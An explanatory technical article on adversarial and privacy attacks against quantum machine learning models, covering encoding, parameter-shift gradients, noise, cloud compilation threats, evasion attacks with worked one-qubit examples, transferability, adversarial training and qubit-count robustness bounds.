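# Security and privacy attacks on quantum machine learning models

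## How quantum models work and where they can be attacked

A quantum machine learning model makes its predictions at least partly by running and measuring a quantum circuit. As with ordinary models, attackers can try to alter its inputs, tamper with its training data, extract information about that data, hide a trigger in the model, or copy it. A quantum model also has some points of attack that an ordinary model lacks, because it converts its data into quantum states, goes through a specialised compiler, gives answers only as averages over random measurements, and usually runs on a processor that its owner rents and never sees.

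Most practical systems split the work between a quantum processor and a classical computer. According to *Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025), this is because near-term machines lack the error correction that most early, purely quantum algorithms need, but can run a short circuit paired with a classical optimizer.

### Qubits, gates and shots

The qubit is the quantum counterpart of the bit. Its state is a combination, or superposition, of the values 0 and 1:

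|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1

The complex numbers α and β are amplitudes, which cannot be measured directly. A measurement returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition. Estimating those probabilities therefore requires preparing and measuring the same state many times. One run of the circuit followed by measurement is called a shot.

Gates change the state before the measurement. Quantum models rely mostly on rotation gates, written R_X, R_Y and R_Z, which turn one qubit by an angle that the programmer chooses. They also need two-qubit gates such as the CNOT, which can entangle qubits, so that the state of the pair can't be described one qubit at a time. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones, and much of the hope for quantum models comes from this exponential growth. A sequence of gates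 is called a circuit. In a parameterized quantum circuit, some of the angles are adjustable, and training sets them as it sets the weights of a neural network.

### From input to prediction

*Quantum Circuit Learning* (Mitarai, Negoro and colleagues, 2018) described a model design that later work still uses. One group of gates writes the input into the qubits, another group with trainable angles transforms the state, and measurement produces averages that a classical computer turns into a prediction.

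Writing the input into the qubits is called encoding. Angle encoding uses each feature of the input (each number that describes it) as the rotation angle of a gate:

|φ(x)⟩ = R_Y(x₁)|0⟩ ⊗ R_Y(x₂)|0⟩ ⊗ … ⊗ R_Y(x_N)|0⟩

The symbol ⊗ joins separate qubits into one register, so N features cost N qubits. Amplitude encoding writes the whole input vector into the amplitudes of one state:

|φ(x)⟩ = Σᵢ xᵢ|i⟩ / ‖x‖

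In this formula, |i⟩ is the i-th string of zeros and ones, and dividing by the vector's length ‖x‖ makes the probabilities add up to one. Encoding N features this way takes only log₂ N qubits, rounded up. *SoK* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also reruns attacks under common conditions, uses a nine-qubit circuit, which takes nine features by angle encoding and 512 by amplitude encoding. However, preparing an arbitrary set of amplitudes takes a complicated circuit with more gates, and on present devices every extra gate adds error.

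Quantum models, like classical ones, are vulnerable to altered inputs, but the encoding determines what an alteration does. Under angle encoding, changing one feature rotates one qubit. Under amplitude encoding, the same change also alters the norm ‖x‖, so every nonzero amplitude in the register changes. The encoding also creates a risk specific to quantum models. As Debus and colleagues point out, a circuit contains the input data as well as the model, so an attacker who reconstructs the circuit may get both.

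The trainable part of the circuit consists of layers, each with a round of rotations and a round of entangling gates. The rotation angles are worth stealing for the same reason as a neural network's weights. An attacker can also insert a few gates into the circuit, which can change the model's behavior without altering the trained angles. *Predominant Aspects on Security for Quantum Machine Learning* (Franco, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of gate injection among the attacks without a direct classical counterpart.

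At the end, the device measures the qubits. By convention, a result of 0 counts as +1 and a result of 1 as −1. This quantity, Z, has a theoretical average between −1 and +1, called the expectation value and written ⟨Z⟩. Classical post-processing turns expectation values into an answer. With two classes, the sign of one value is enough. Mitarai and colleagues simulated a six-qubit circuit that learned two classes from 200 labeled points. Instead of using the sign, they passed the values of two qubits through the softmax function, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Nowmi and colleagues feed the values into an ordinary neural network layer.

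As with any prediction service, a customer can collect many answers and use them to imitate the model or to test whether a given record was in its training set. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the measurement stage as a point of attack common to quantum and classical models. However, some of its own examples apply only to quantum models, because the attackers exploit readout errors, in which the device misreads a qubit.

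### A model with one qubit

A single qubit is enough to follow all this with exact numbers. Start from |0⟩ and rotate it by the input x:

R_Y(x)|0⟩ = cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩

Measurement gives 0 with probability cos²(x/2) and 1 with probability sin²(x/2). Counting these results as +1 and −1, the average is

f(x) = cos²(x/2) − sin²(x/2) = cos x

The model predicts class A when f(x) is positive and class B when it is negative. For inputs between 0 and π, the boundary lies at π/2, or about 1.571. An input of 1.5 gives f = 0.071, so the model predicts class A, while an input of 1.6 gives f = −0.029, so it predicts class B.

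This model has no trainable parameters yet. Adding a gate R_Y(θ) after the encoding gives it one. Rotations about the same axis add up, so the output becomes cos(x + θ) and the boundary moves to π/2 − θ. Training means choosing θ so that the boundary separates the labeled examples. Whoever supplies those examples can therefore influence where the boundary ends up, as with any other trained model.

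### Gradients and the training loop

To choose its angles, a model needs the gradient: the rate at which the output changes with each of them. Neural networks get theirs by backpropagation, which stores intermediate results and works backward through them. Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware*, explain why this fails inside a quantum circuit, where measuring an intermediate state disturbs the rest of the computation. They use the parameter-shift rule instead. The processor runs the same circuit twice, with one angle shifted up and then down by π/2, and the classical computer halves the difference. For the one-qubit model:

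df/dx = [f(x + π/2) − f(x − π/2)] / 2 = [cos(x + π/2) − cos(x − π/2)] / 2 = (−sin x − sin x) / 2 = −sin x

The rule gives the exact slope, unlike the usual approximation from two nearby points, because the output depends on a rotation angle only through a constant, a sine and a cosine. Schuld and colleagues prove a more general version for gates of the form e^(−iμG), where the matrix G has only two eigenvalues, r and −r. The derivative with respect to μ is then r[f(μ + s) − f(μ − s)], with s = π/(4r). R_Y is the case r = 1/2. *Estimating the gradient and higher-order derivatives on quantum hardware* (2020) extends the rule to other shifts s by dividing the difference by 2 sin s instead of 2. Tiny shifts make this divisor small and so magnify any random error in the two averages, while a shift of π/2 magnifies it least.

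Training alternates between the classical computer and the quantum processor. The computer sends the circuit with its current angles, the processor returns averages, and the computer calculates the loss L, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The computer then updates each angle by θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the step size, and sends the circuit again. With 100 angles and 1,000 shots per average, one gradient for one training example takes 200,000 shots. Nowmi and colleagues note that this expense makes poisoned training data more damaging, because the victim must pay to train the model again. Some circuits also have barren plateaus, training landscapes whose gradients shrink exponentially with the number of qubits and soon become smaller than the random error.

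An attacker can use the same rule. Under angle encoding, the input x is itself a rotation angle, so the derivative with respect to x shows which way to push the input to change the answer. A customer who receives f(x) from the one-qubit model could compute this derivative from two ordinary queries, at x + π/2 and x − π/2, without seeing the circuit. Larger models may encode the same feature in several gates, in which case two queries no longer give the exact derivative.

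### Shot noise and device noise

The processor estimates cos x by averaging the results of S shots. The random error in that average is called shot noise, and its standard deviation is √((1 − f²)/S), where f = cos x. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many shots. At x = 1.5 the true value is 0.071, but the standard deviation with 100 shots is 0.10, so the model returns the wrong sign about one time in five. With 1,000 shots, the chance of a wrong sign falls to about 1%.

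A perfect device would still have shot noise. Real devices add errors of their own, from imprecise gates, readout, and contact with the surroundings. Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical qubit error rates between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, against roughly 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁸ for classical systems. The standard simplified model of such errors is depolarizing noise, which replaces the qubit's state by a completely random one with probability p:

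ρ → (1 − p)ρ + p I/2

The matrix ρ describes a state that may be partly random, and I/2 is a qubit that gives 0 and 1 equally often whatever the measurement. Such a qubit averages to zero, so applying this noise once turns cos x into (1 − p) cos x. After 50 noisy gates with p = 0.01, about 61% of the signal remains. The sign and the boundary stay the same, but telling the two classes apart near the boundary takes nearly three times as many shots. Some papers define p differently. Nowmi and colleagues describe the replacement above, but their printed formula applies one of three equally likely errors with total probability p, which is equivalent to a replacement with probability 4p/3.

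Device noise matters for security because an attacker may be able to raise it, and so degrade a quantum model without touching its data, code or parameters.

### Compilation and the path through the cloud

A circuit as the developer writes it will seldom run on a given processor, which supports only certain gates and connects only certain pairs of qubits. Transpilation rewrites the circuit to fit. IBM's *Introduction to transpilation* lists six stages:

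1. Break large gates into one- and two-qubit gates.
2. Assign the circuit's qubits to physical ones.
3. Insert SWAP gates, which exchange the states of two qubits, where the connections require it.
4. Translate everything into the device's own gates.
5. Look for a more efficient equivalent.
6. Account for idle time, if the user asks for it.

Customers can do all this on their own computers, and IBM accepts only circuits that already fit the device's instruction set.

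A compiled circuit still contains the model's secrets in rearranged form. In the one-qubit example, an optimizing compiler would merge R_Y(x) and R_Y(θ) into a single rotation by x + θ. Anyone who reads the compiled circuit and knows x can subtract it to recover the trained parameter θ. Malicious compilers are a long-standing concern in ordinary software too, but those compilers do not normally receive a model's weights and the customer's data as instructions. *A Survey on Security with Quantum Computing* (2026) says that an untrusted cloud may also be able to tell from a circuit whether it uses angle or amplitude encoding.

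The customer then sends the compiled circuit to a cloud service. *How Amazon Braket works*, AWS's guide to its quantum cloud service, describes a job as a circuit with its measurement instructions, a number of shots and some metadata. The job waits in a queue until the chosen device is free, then runs, and the results are stored in the customer's account. The processors are in facilities run by third-party operators, so the customer depends on at least two companies. A training loop repeats this process many times.

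Rahman, Haghparast and Mikkonen (2026), in *An End-to-End Threat Model for the Quantum-as-a-Service Pipeline*, divide the pipeline into six stages, from the developer's machine to the repetition of the loop. Many of the threats they list apply to any cloud service, such as a stolen access token or a software package with a misleadingly familiar name. Others require a quantum processor, such as tampering with calibration, the routine tuning of the qubits. They also list the lack of a verifiable log of what the processor executed, which makes it hard for a customer to show afterwards that something went wrong.

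### Who attacks, and with what access

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, while a gray-box attacker knows part of it, such as the encoding or the compiled circuit. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns to queries, or can only supply data. The table shows these levels alongside the five attackers who recur in the literature. One of them, the co-tenant, is another customer whose circuit runs on the same processor at the same time. Co-tenants can exploit crosstalk, which occurs when operations on one qubit unintentionally affect its neighbors.

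| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Usual access | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Training examples and labels | Black-box; gray-box if the encoding is known | The same attacker |
| Querying customer | Inputs and returned predictions | Black-box | The same attacker |
| Co-tenant | Neighboring qubits | Black- or gray-box | Shared servers, but without qubit crosstalk |
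| Malicious compiler | The circuit, with data and trained angles in its gates | Gray- or white-box | Tampered build tools |
| Insider at the provider | Compiled circuits, calibration, raw results | Gray- or white-box | Cloud insider, but without control of qubits |

Researchers define white-box access differently. Razavi-Far and colleagues define it as knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters, gradients, and training data. Nowmi and colleagues also include control over compilation and hardware. Their definition therefore covers both an attacker who only calculates gradients to alter an input and one who rewrites the victim's circuit, although the second needs far more than knowledge of the model.

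Attacks also differ in when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input while the model is in use, causing a wrong prediction. A backdoor attack spans both stages, since the attacker plants hidden behavior beforehand and activates it later with a chosen trigger. Debus and colleagues link such steps into multi-stage attacks, in which the attacker spies on a circuit to prepare for tampering with it.

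The experiments repeatedly use two measures, relative accuracy and attack success rate. Relative accuracy is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack, so a model that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.5. This ratio is misleading when the model was already poor. On a malware task with 23 classes, one noisy model that Nowmi and colleagues attacked reached a relative accuracy of 3.33 because its accuracy without attack was 4.9%, close to guessing. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. It also needs a baseline, because a model that guesses at random among ten classes will pick the attacker's chosen class 10% of the time without an attack.

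## Small input changes that cause misclassification

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input that raises the loss L as far as possible while staying too small to attract attention:

maximize L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here f is the trained model, y is the correct label and ε is the maximum size of the attacker's change to the input. After training has adjusted the parameters θ to lower the loss on fixed inputs, the attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

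### Computing the change

The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL contains the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. FGSM ignores how steep each slope is and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This works well if the slopes stay roughly constant over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for slopes that change, by taking smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

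xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ))]

If a feature moves more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to that limit. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack uses it to increase the loss. Some quantum papers use the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the same steps but starts from the original input, whereas PGD often starts from a random point nearby.

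Nothing in these formulas depends on what kind of model f is. By the chain rule, the slope for feature i is

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂L/∂fₖ)(∂fₖ/∂xᵢ)

where fₖ is the model's k-th output. The first factor is ordinary arithmetic on the outputs, and only the second involves the circuit. Under angle encoding, the parameter-shift rule supplies it, although on hardware each such slope costs many shots. Under amplitude encoding that rule does not apply to the features, but the slope still has a simple form. If a real symmetric matrix A stands for the trained circuit together with the final measurement, then

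f(x) = xᵀAx / ‖x‖² and ∇f = 2(Ax − f(x)x) / ‖x‖²

An attacker who knows the circuit can calculate the gradient with respect to the input x on an ordinary computer if the circuit is small enough to simulate. Amplitude encoding discards the length of the vector x, so the gradient is always perpendicular to x. Brightening every pixel of an image by the same factor therefore doesn't change the model's output, and an attacker has to alter the pixels relative to one another.

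### The attack on one qubit

In the one-qubit model, f(x) = cos x and the boundary between classes A and B is at x ≈ 1.571. An input of 1.40 gives an output of 0.17, so the model predicts A. If A is correct, a simple choice of loss is L = −f(x), whose slope at this point is sin 1.40 = 0.985. The slope is positive, so FGSM increases x. With ε = 0.20, the new input is 1.60, the output is −0.03 and the label flips to B. Any step above 0.171 would have been enough.

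The quantum states that encode the two inputs are nearly the same. Physicists measure this with the fidelity F, the squared overlap of two states, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when a measurement can tell them apart with certainty:

F = |⟨φ(1.40)|φ(1.60)⟩|² = cos²(0.10) = 0.99

A fidelity of 0.99 may sound too high for a change of label. But for two states without any randomness of their own, and any measured quantity that lies between −1 and +1, the outputs can differ by as much as

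|f(x*) − f(x)| ≤ 2√(1 − F)

At a fidelity of F = 0.99, the output can shift by at most 0.20, and the attack shifts it by 0.199. Because the limit grows with the square root of the fidelity loss, a 1% loss permits a shift of a tenth of the output's whole range. This matters because papers on these attacks often give the fidelity as evidence that an input change was small.

PGD would do no better here, since the slope has the same sign from 1.40 to 1.60. PGD helps when a circuit encodes the same feature several times. Three successive gates R_Y(x) give the output cos 3x, which crosses zero more often. Starting from x = 0.4 with a deliberately large budget of 1.2, FGSM jumps over the class B region to 1.6, where the output is 0.09 and the label is A again. PGD with steps of 0.3 passes through 0.7 and reaches 1.0, where the output is −0.99. It then alternates between 1.3 and 1.0, both well inside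 class B.

### Images, phases of matter and quantum states in simulation

Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) gave the first broad demonstration of these attacks in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (a 2026 survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues has the same title). They simulated amplitude-encoded classifiers, starting with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels so that the 256 values fit into the amplitudes of eight qubits. One classifier told 1s from 9s with 98% accuracy, and another distinguished 1, 3, 7 and 9 with 91.6% accuracy.

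An attacker with full knowledge of the two-digit model reduced its accuracy to zero with five rounds of BIM. The altered digits looked almost unchanged, and the average fidelity stayed above 0.73, which Lu and colleagues consider fairly high for a state space of that size. Under the limit above, however, a fidelity of 0.73 allows the output to shift by up to about 1.04, just over half its range, so the attack wasn't small in terms of what a measurement can detect. A single FGSM step also reduced the accuracy to zero, at an average fidelity of 0.90.

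They also ran targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer. On the four-digit task, BIM cut accuracy to between 0% and 6.6%, depending on the chosen digit, with fidelities around 0.94. They conclude that an attacker can make the classifier label any image as any chosen digit. Low accuracy alone doesn't show this, because some images may have been misclassified as other digits.

The subtlest attack targeted a model that classified simulated images of cold atoms by whether the atoms were in a topological phase, a state of matter defined by a global property that small local disturbances don't alter. Three BIM steps reduced accuracy from around 90% to 31.6% at an average fidelity of 0.988. Although the images come from a global pattern, the classifier evidently relied on details that a small change could disturb.

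Quantum models can also take quantum states as input, with no encoding step. Lu and colleagues attacked a classifier of this kind on states of the Ising model, a chain of interacting spins that is magnetically ordered or disordered depending on the strength of an external field. The classifier identified the phase of eight-spin lowest-energy states with about 98% accuracy. Ten BIM steps reduced this to zero, even for states far from the phase transition.

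Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this last attack would be hard to carry out in a laboratory, because it requires a very precise operation on all the qubits at once. A more practical attacker would rotate each qubit separately. With this restriction, accuracy on the digit task was still 14% after six BIM steps, and the fidelity had fallen to 0.2. An attacker who can edit the pixels before encoding does not face this restriction, so the stronger, unrestricted results are the relevant ones for ordinary data.

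Random disturbances do much less damage. In the same simulations, depolarizing noise lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the loss of fidelity, without the sudden collapse that the attacks produced. The direction of the change matters more than its size. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) reports a related contrast for a two-qubit classifier of points in two interlocking crescents. Attacks that followed the gradient of the input were effective, while shifting the rotation angles of the encoded state left accuracy near 88%.

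### An attack on a superconducting processor

These results all came from simulations, and errors in a real device could in principle have spoiled such finely tuned changes. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, tested this on ten qubits of a 36-qubit chip. Their model had to distinguish medical scans of hands from scans of breasts, again at 16 × 16 pixels. Amplitude encoding would have needed too complicated a circuit, so they appended four zeros to the 256 pixel values, spread them over 26 rounds of single-qubit rotations, and added one trainable parameter to each of the 260 angles. They trained the model with gradients measured on the chip.

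The trained classifier was 97% accurate on the 100 test scans. Ren and colleagues then used gradient ascent on the loss to compute the altered scans on an ordinary computer and ran them on the chip, where the classifier mislabeled every one. So a change computed on a classical simulation of the model can still cause misclassification despite the device's errors, at least when the device is as good as this one, which had average gate fidelities above 99.4% even for two-qubit gates. The attacker needed the trained angles and a circuit small enough to simulate.

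They also attacked quantum data on the chip. The inputs were states of ten interacting qubits, which either spread their initial pattern through the system or kept it in place. The attacker applied a few small rotations to each qubit, chosen using measurements on the device. In a sample of 20 states, the classifier mislabeled all of those that had kept their pattern and half of those that had spread it. The attack worked better than the local attack in Lu and colleagues' digit simulation might have suggested, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

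### Are quantum models easier to attack than classical ones?

These experiments show that quantum classifiers, like ordinary neural networks, are vulnerable. Nowmi and colleagues attacked both kinds with the same methods and budgets. They simulated their nine-qubit models without noise and tested them on all ten MNIST digits and on the malware data. The table gives the relative accuracy for two-layer circuits, with the implied accuracy in brackets.

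| Data and attack | Classical network | Angle encoding | Amplitude encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 1 (97%) | 1 (66%) | 1 (51%) |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.98 (95%) | 0.49 (32%) | 0.30 (15%) |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 0.33 (32%) | 0.05 (3%) | 0.10 (5%) |
| Malware, no attack | 1 (96%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (40%) |
| Malware, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.97 (93%) | 0.39 (19%) | 0.34 (14%) |
| Malware, FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 0.30 (29%) | 0.32 (16%) | 0.02 (1%) |
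| Malware, PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.10 (10%) | 0.31 (15%) | 0.01 (0%) |
| Malware, PGD, ε = 0.15 | 0.02 (2%) | 0.26 (13%) | 0.00 (0%) |

At the smallest perturbation budget, the classical network loses little accuracy, while the quantum models lose at least half of theirs. Under FGSM at ε = 0.10 on the malware data, the classical network still classifies nearly twice as many samples correctly as the angle-encoded model, so the angle-encoded model's slightly higher ratio (0.32 versus 0.30) is an artifact of the metric.

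The angle-encoded model also has the higher actual accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy barely changes with the attacker's budget, falling from 19% at ε = 0.01 to 13% at ε = 0.15. Nowmi and colleagues attribute this resistance to angle encoding's separate treatment of each feature, and they may be right that some samples are hard to push into another class. Accuracy can also stay this flat when the gradients give the attacker no useful direction, in which case another method might succeed where PGD failed.

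The more serious problem is that the models did not receive the same inputs. To fit nine qubits, Nowmi and colleagues compressed the data with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a smaller number of weighted combinations of them. The angle-encoded model received nine of these combinations and the amplitude-encoded model received 512, while the classical network received the full data. They attribute most of the accuracy gap without an attack to this imbalance, but do not mention it again when discussing the evasion results.

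The compression also makes ε ambiguous, because the paper's main text does not state whether the budget applies before or after compression. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each component is a weighted sum of them in which the squared weights add up to one. If an attacker may change every pixel by 0.01, a component can move by as much as √784 × 0.01 = 0.28. If the budget applies to the components themselves, each can move by only 0.01. The same ε could therefore allow changes to a component that differ by a factor of up to 28. The paper also does not report results for a classical network trained on the same nine or 512 components, which would have been a fairer comparison.

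With 50 layers, the amplitude-encoded model reached 92.6% accuracy on MNIST, close to the classical network's 96.6%, and its 512 components are not a drastic reduction from 784 pixels. But FGSM at ε = 0.01 left it with a relative accuracy of 0.30, or about 28% of images correct, against 95% for the classical network. Poor training and heavy compression cannot explain much of that difference, although the doubt about ε remains.

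Nowmi and colleagues think amplitude encoding causes these misclassifications because small changes in the input produce large displacements of the quantum state. Amplitude encoding doesn't generally have this effect. If the length of the change is 3% of the length of the input, the fidelity between the original and changed states stays above 0.999, and no expectation value can move by more than 0.06. For so small a shift to flip a label, something must magnify it. The ordinary neural network layer that follows the measurement in these models could do this.

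The evidence indicates that these particular quantum models, as built and trained, were much more fragile under small input changes than the classical network they were compared with, but it doesn't show that the quantum circuit was the reason.

### Attacks transferred from another model

The attacks described so far require knowledge of the trained model. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute, compute altered inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. Such transferred attacks are common among classical networks. For quantum models, the question is whether inputs computed against a classical substitute also fool the quantum target.

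Lu and colleagues altered images to cause errors in two classical networks trained on the same four digits as the quantum classifier. The altered images reduced the classical networks' accuracy to 1% or less. Many of the changes, though far from all, also worked on the quantum classifier, whose accuracy fell from about 92% on clean images to between 52% and 68%.

In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) drew a more optimistic conclusion from larger simulations. They used circuits with 200 or more layers and full-sized images of digits, clothing, vehicles and faces, encoded in the amplitudes of 10 or 12 qubits. Changes computed against a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, also caused ResNet18, a deeper classical network, to misclassify images. The 200-layer quantum model largely resisted these changes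 and kept reasonable accuracy even at budgets above 0.2. However, changes computed against the quantum model also caused the classical networks to misclassify images.

To explain the asymmetry, West and colleagues examined the changes. Those aimed at classical networks looked like fine-grained static, while those aimed at the quantum model made recognizable changes to the clothing, such as filling the gap between two trouser legs or adding sleeves to a T-shirt. They infer that the quantum model had learned the broad shapes of the images, while the classical networks relied on subtle patterns that are informative but easy to disturb. Changing the broad shapes would then affect both kinds of model, but changing the subtle patterns would affect only the classical ones. They see this as a possible quantum advantage in robustness.

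In both sets of results, classical attacks worked less well on the quantum model than on classical networks, but the conclusions differ on whether quantum computation is the reason. Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, object that West and colleagues did not examine the effects of training time, learning rate and regularization (a penalty during training that discourages extreme parameter values). Any of these can change the robustness of a quantum or classical model.

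For their own test, Wendlinger and colleagues drew 16 × 16 images of four simple symbols, such as a minus and a plus sign. They chose them so that a meaningful change is easy to recognize: adding a vertical bar turns a minus into a plus. They compared an amplitude-encoded quantum model, a second quantum model that encodes each pixel repeatedly as a rotation angle, a small convolutional network and what they call a Fourier network. The Fourier network is classical, but it imitates the mathematical form of the second quantum model. A circuit with repeated angle encoding always computes a sum of waves,

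f(x) = Σ_ω c_ω e^(iωx)

in which the encoding determines the available frequencies ω and the trained gates determine the coefficients c_ω. An ordinary network with sines and cosines in its middle layer can compute sums of the same kind.

In this experiment, attacks transferred between quantum and classical models in both directions. The Fourier network, a classical model similar in form to the quantum models, behaved partly like each type, which weakens the idea that quantum models are inherently protected. But the task was easy, with only 1,000 training images and near-perfect accuracy for every model. The experiment does not show that West and colleagues' models would have lost their resistance on photographs of faces if trained differently.

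An attacker can also use a quantum model, rather than a classical one, as the substitute. West and colleagues computed input changes against their 200-layer quantum model and applied them to an independently trained one with 500 layers. The changes transferred, though less strongly than attacks between classical networks. Both models ran on classical computers, so an attacker could train a similar substitute without access to quantum hardware. Resistance to attacks computed on classical networks would offer little protection against an attacker who did this. It might offer more for circuits too large to simulate.

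### Training against the attack

The usual defense is adversarial training, which includes altered inputs, with their correct labels, in the training data. In its full form it replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all allowed δ

Suppose the one-qubit model must put the input 1.40 in class A and 1.90 in class B. The boundary at 1.571 separates them, but a change of 0.20 can move the first input across it. Adversarial training adds the worst cases to the training data, 1.60 labeled A and 1.70 labeled B. Setting θ to −0.079 moves the boundary to 1.65, so both original inputs stay correctly classified under any change up to 0.20. If the second input had been 1.70 instead of 1.90, no boundary could have protected both against changes of that size.

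Lu and colleagues trained a model to classify handwritten digits using 20,000 clean images and an altered version of each. In every round of training, they computed new changes against the current parameters, using three steps of BIM. Final accuracy was above 98% on both clean and altered test images. They caution that the trained model performs less well against a different method of attack, and that this defense tends to help more against attackers who know the model than against those who don't. They attribute this to gradient masking, in which training can leave the model with gradients that mislead an attacker who follows them, while the harmful changes still exist and an attacker can find them using a substitute model.

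On the superconducting chip, Ren and colleagues retrained their classifier from scratch on equal shares of original and altered scans. After about 25 rounds, it classified both kinds almost perfectly. The output for one altered hand scan changed from −0.26 ("breast") to +0.18 ("hand"). However, in the procedure they describe, the altered scans come from an attack on the original classifier, so the result shows only that the retrained classifier withstands changes designed for its predecessor. An attacker who knew about the defense would compute new changes against the retrained classifier, which is a much harder test.

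West and colleagues tested adversarial training more widely, using 200-layer models, budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three attack methods. It improved accuracy when the attacker knew the quantum model, but did not fully restore it. It made almost no difference against attacks transferred from a classical network, which the model already resisted. It also barely helped against attacks transferred from the 500-layer quantum model, which is troubling because the model was vulnerable to these attacks even though the attacker knew the least. Classical networks gained more from adversarial training, keeping high accuracy on the clothing images against changes computed for the quantum model.

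A different approach is to limit how fast the output can change, without choosing an attack to train against. The measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For circuits that encode inputs through gates e^(−i(wⱼᵀx + θⱼ)Hⱼ), with trainable weights wⱼ, Wendlinger and colleagues use an upper limit derived by Berberich and colleagues:

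L = 2‖M‖ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖

Here L is the limit, not the loss, M is the measured quantity and Hⱼ is the matrix that generates the rotation. In the one-qubit model, M is Z (norm 1), H is half the Pauli matrix Y (norm 1/2) and w is 1, so L = 1. A step of 0.20 can therefore move the output by at most 0.20, consistent with the 0.199 found earlier. If training raised w to 3, the same step could move the output three times as far. Wendlinger and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss and found that it made their quantum models more robust. This penalty does not apply to amplitude encoding, which has no such weights.

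West and colleagues also proposed detecting attacks by running a classical and a quantum model side by side and raising an alarm when their outputs differ. On the clothing images, one pair flagged 736 of 1,000 altered inputs, but also 227 of 1,000 clean ones. If one input in a hundred were an attack, only about 3% of the alarms would be genuine. West and colleagues expect fewer false alarms once quantum models become more accurate. Even then, an attack that led both models to the same wrong answer would raise no alarm, and their own transfer results show that changes computed against the quantum model also fool the classical one.

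## Whether more qubits make a model easier to fool

The attacks described so far targeted small models, mostly of eight to twelve qubits, so they don't show what happens as models grow. A mathematical argument from 2019 suggests that the change an attacker needs to make shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. The argument holds for inputs chosen at random from all possible quantum states, which real inputs are not. Later work finds a much weaker dependence on the number of qubits.

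### Why random states lie near the boundary

On an ordinary globe, half of the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator. On a sphere with more dimensions, the share is larger. A point on a unit sphere in D dimensions has D coordinates whose squares add up to one, so a typical coordinate, such as the point's height above the equator, is only about 1/√D in size. In 2,048 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies within 2.5 degrees of the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. It also applies to any other boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves, because at least as much of the surface lies within a given distance of that boundary as lies within the same distance of the equator.

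The state of n qubits is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. It has d = 2ⁿ complex amplitudes, each with a real and an imaginary part, so ten qubits give 2,048 dimensions and 20 qubits give about 2.1 million. A two-class model divides this sphere into two regions. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) calculate that if the model classifies by the sign of ⟨Z⟩, its squared output averages 1/(d + 1) over random states. A typical output therefore has a magnitude of about 0.031 with ten qubits and 0.001 with 20.

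An attacker can easily push such outputs across zero. But the model would hardly be usable even without an attack, because with 20 qubits it would take about a million shots to make the shot noise as small as the typical output.

### The bound for 10 and 20 qubits

Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, turned this into a limit that applies to any classifier. They represent each input state by the operation U that prepares it from a fixed starting state, and they draw U uniformly at random from all possible operations. The attacker replaces U with V. The size of the change is the Hilbert-Schmidt distance, which adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices and takes the square root:

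D(U, V) = √Tr[(U − V)†(U − V)]

Suppose the model misclassifies a share μ of random inputs without an attack, and its owner wants an attacker to be able to cause errors on at most a share R. The attacker's changes must then stay below a size ε that satisfies

ε² < (4/d) ln[2 / (μ(1 − R))]

The proof expands the set of misclassified inputs outward. Even a small set covers half the space after a short expansion. Almost all of the remaining space then lies close to the expanded set's edge, so a second short expansion covers it.

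With μ = 5% and R = 50%, the limit on ε is 0.131 for ten qubits and 0.0041 for 20. For comparison, two random operations are typically about 45 apart with ten qubits and 1,448 apart with 20. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) gives slightly larger limits, 0.178 and 0.0056, because it adds the two expansions before squaring. In both versions, going from ten to 20 qubits reduces the limit by a factor of 32.

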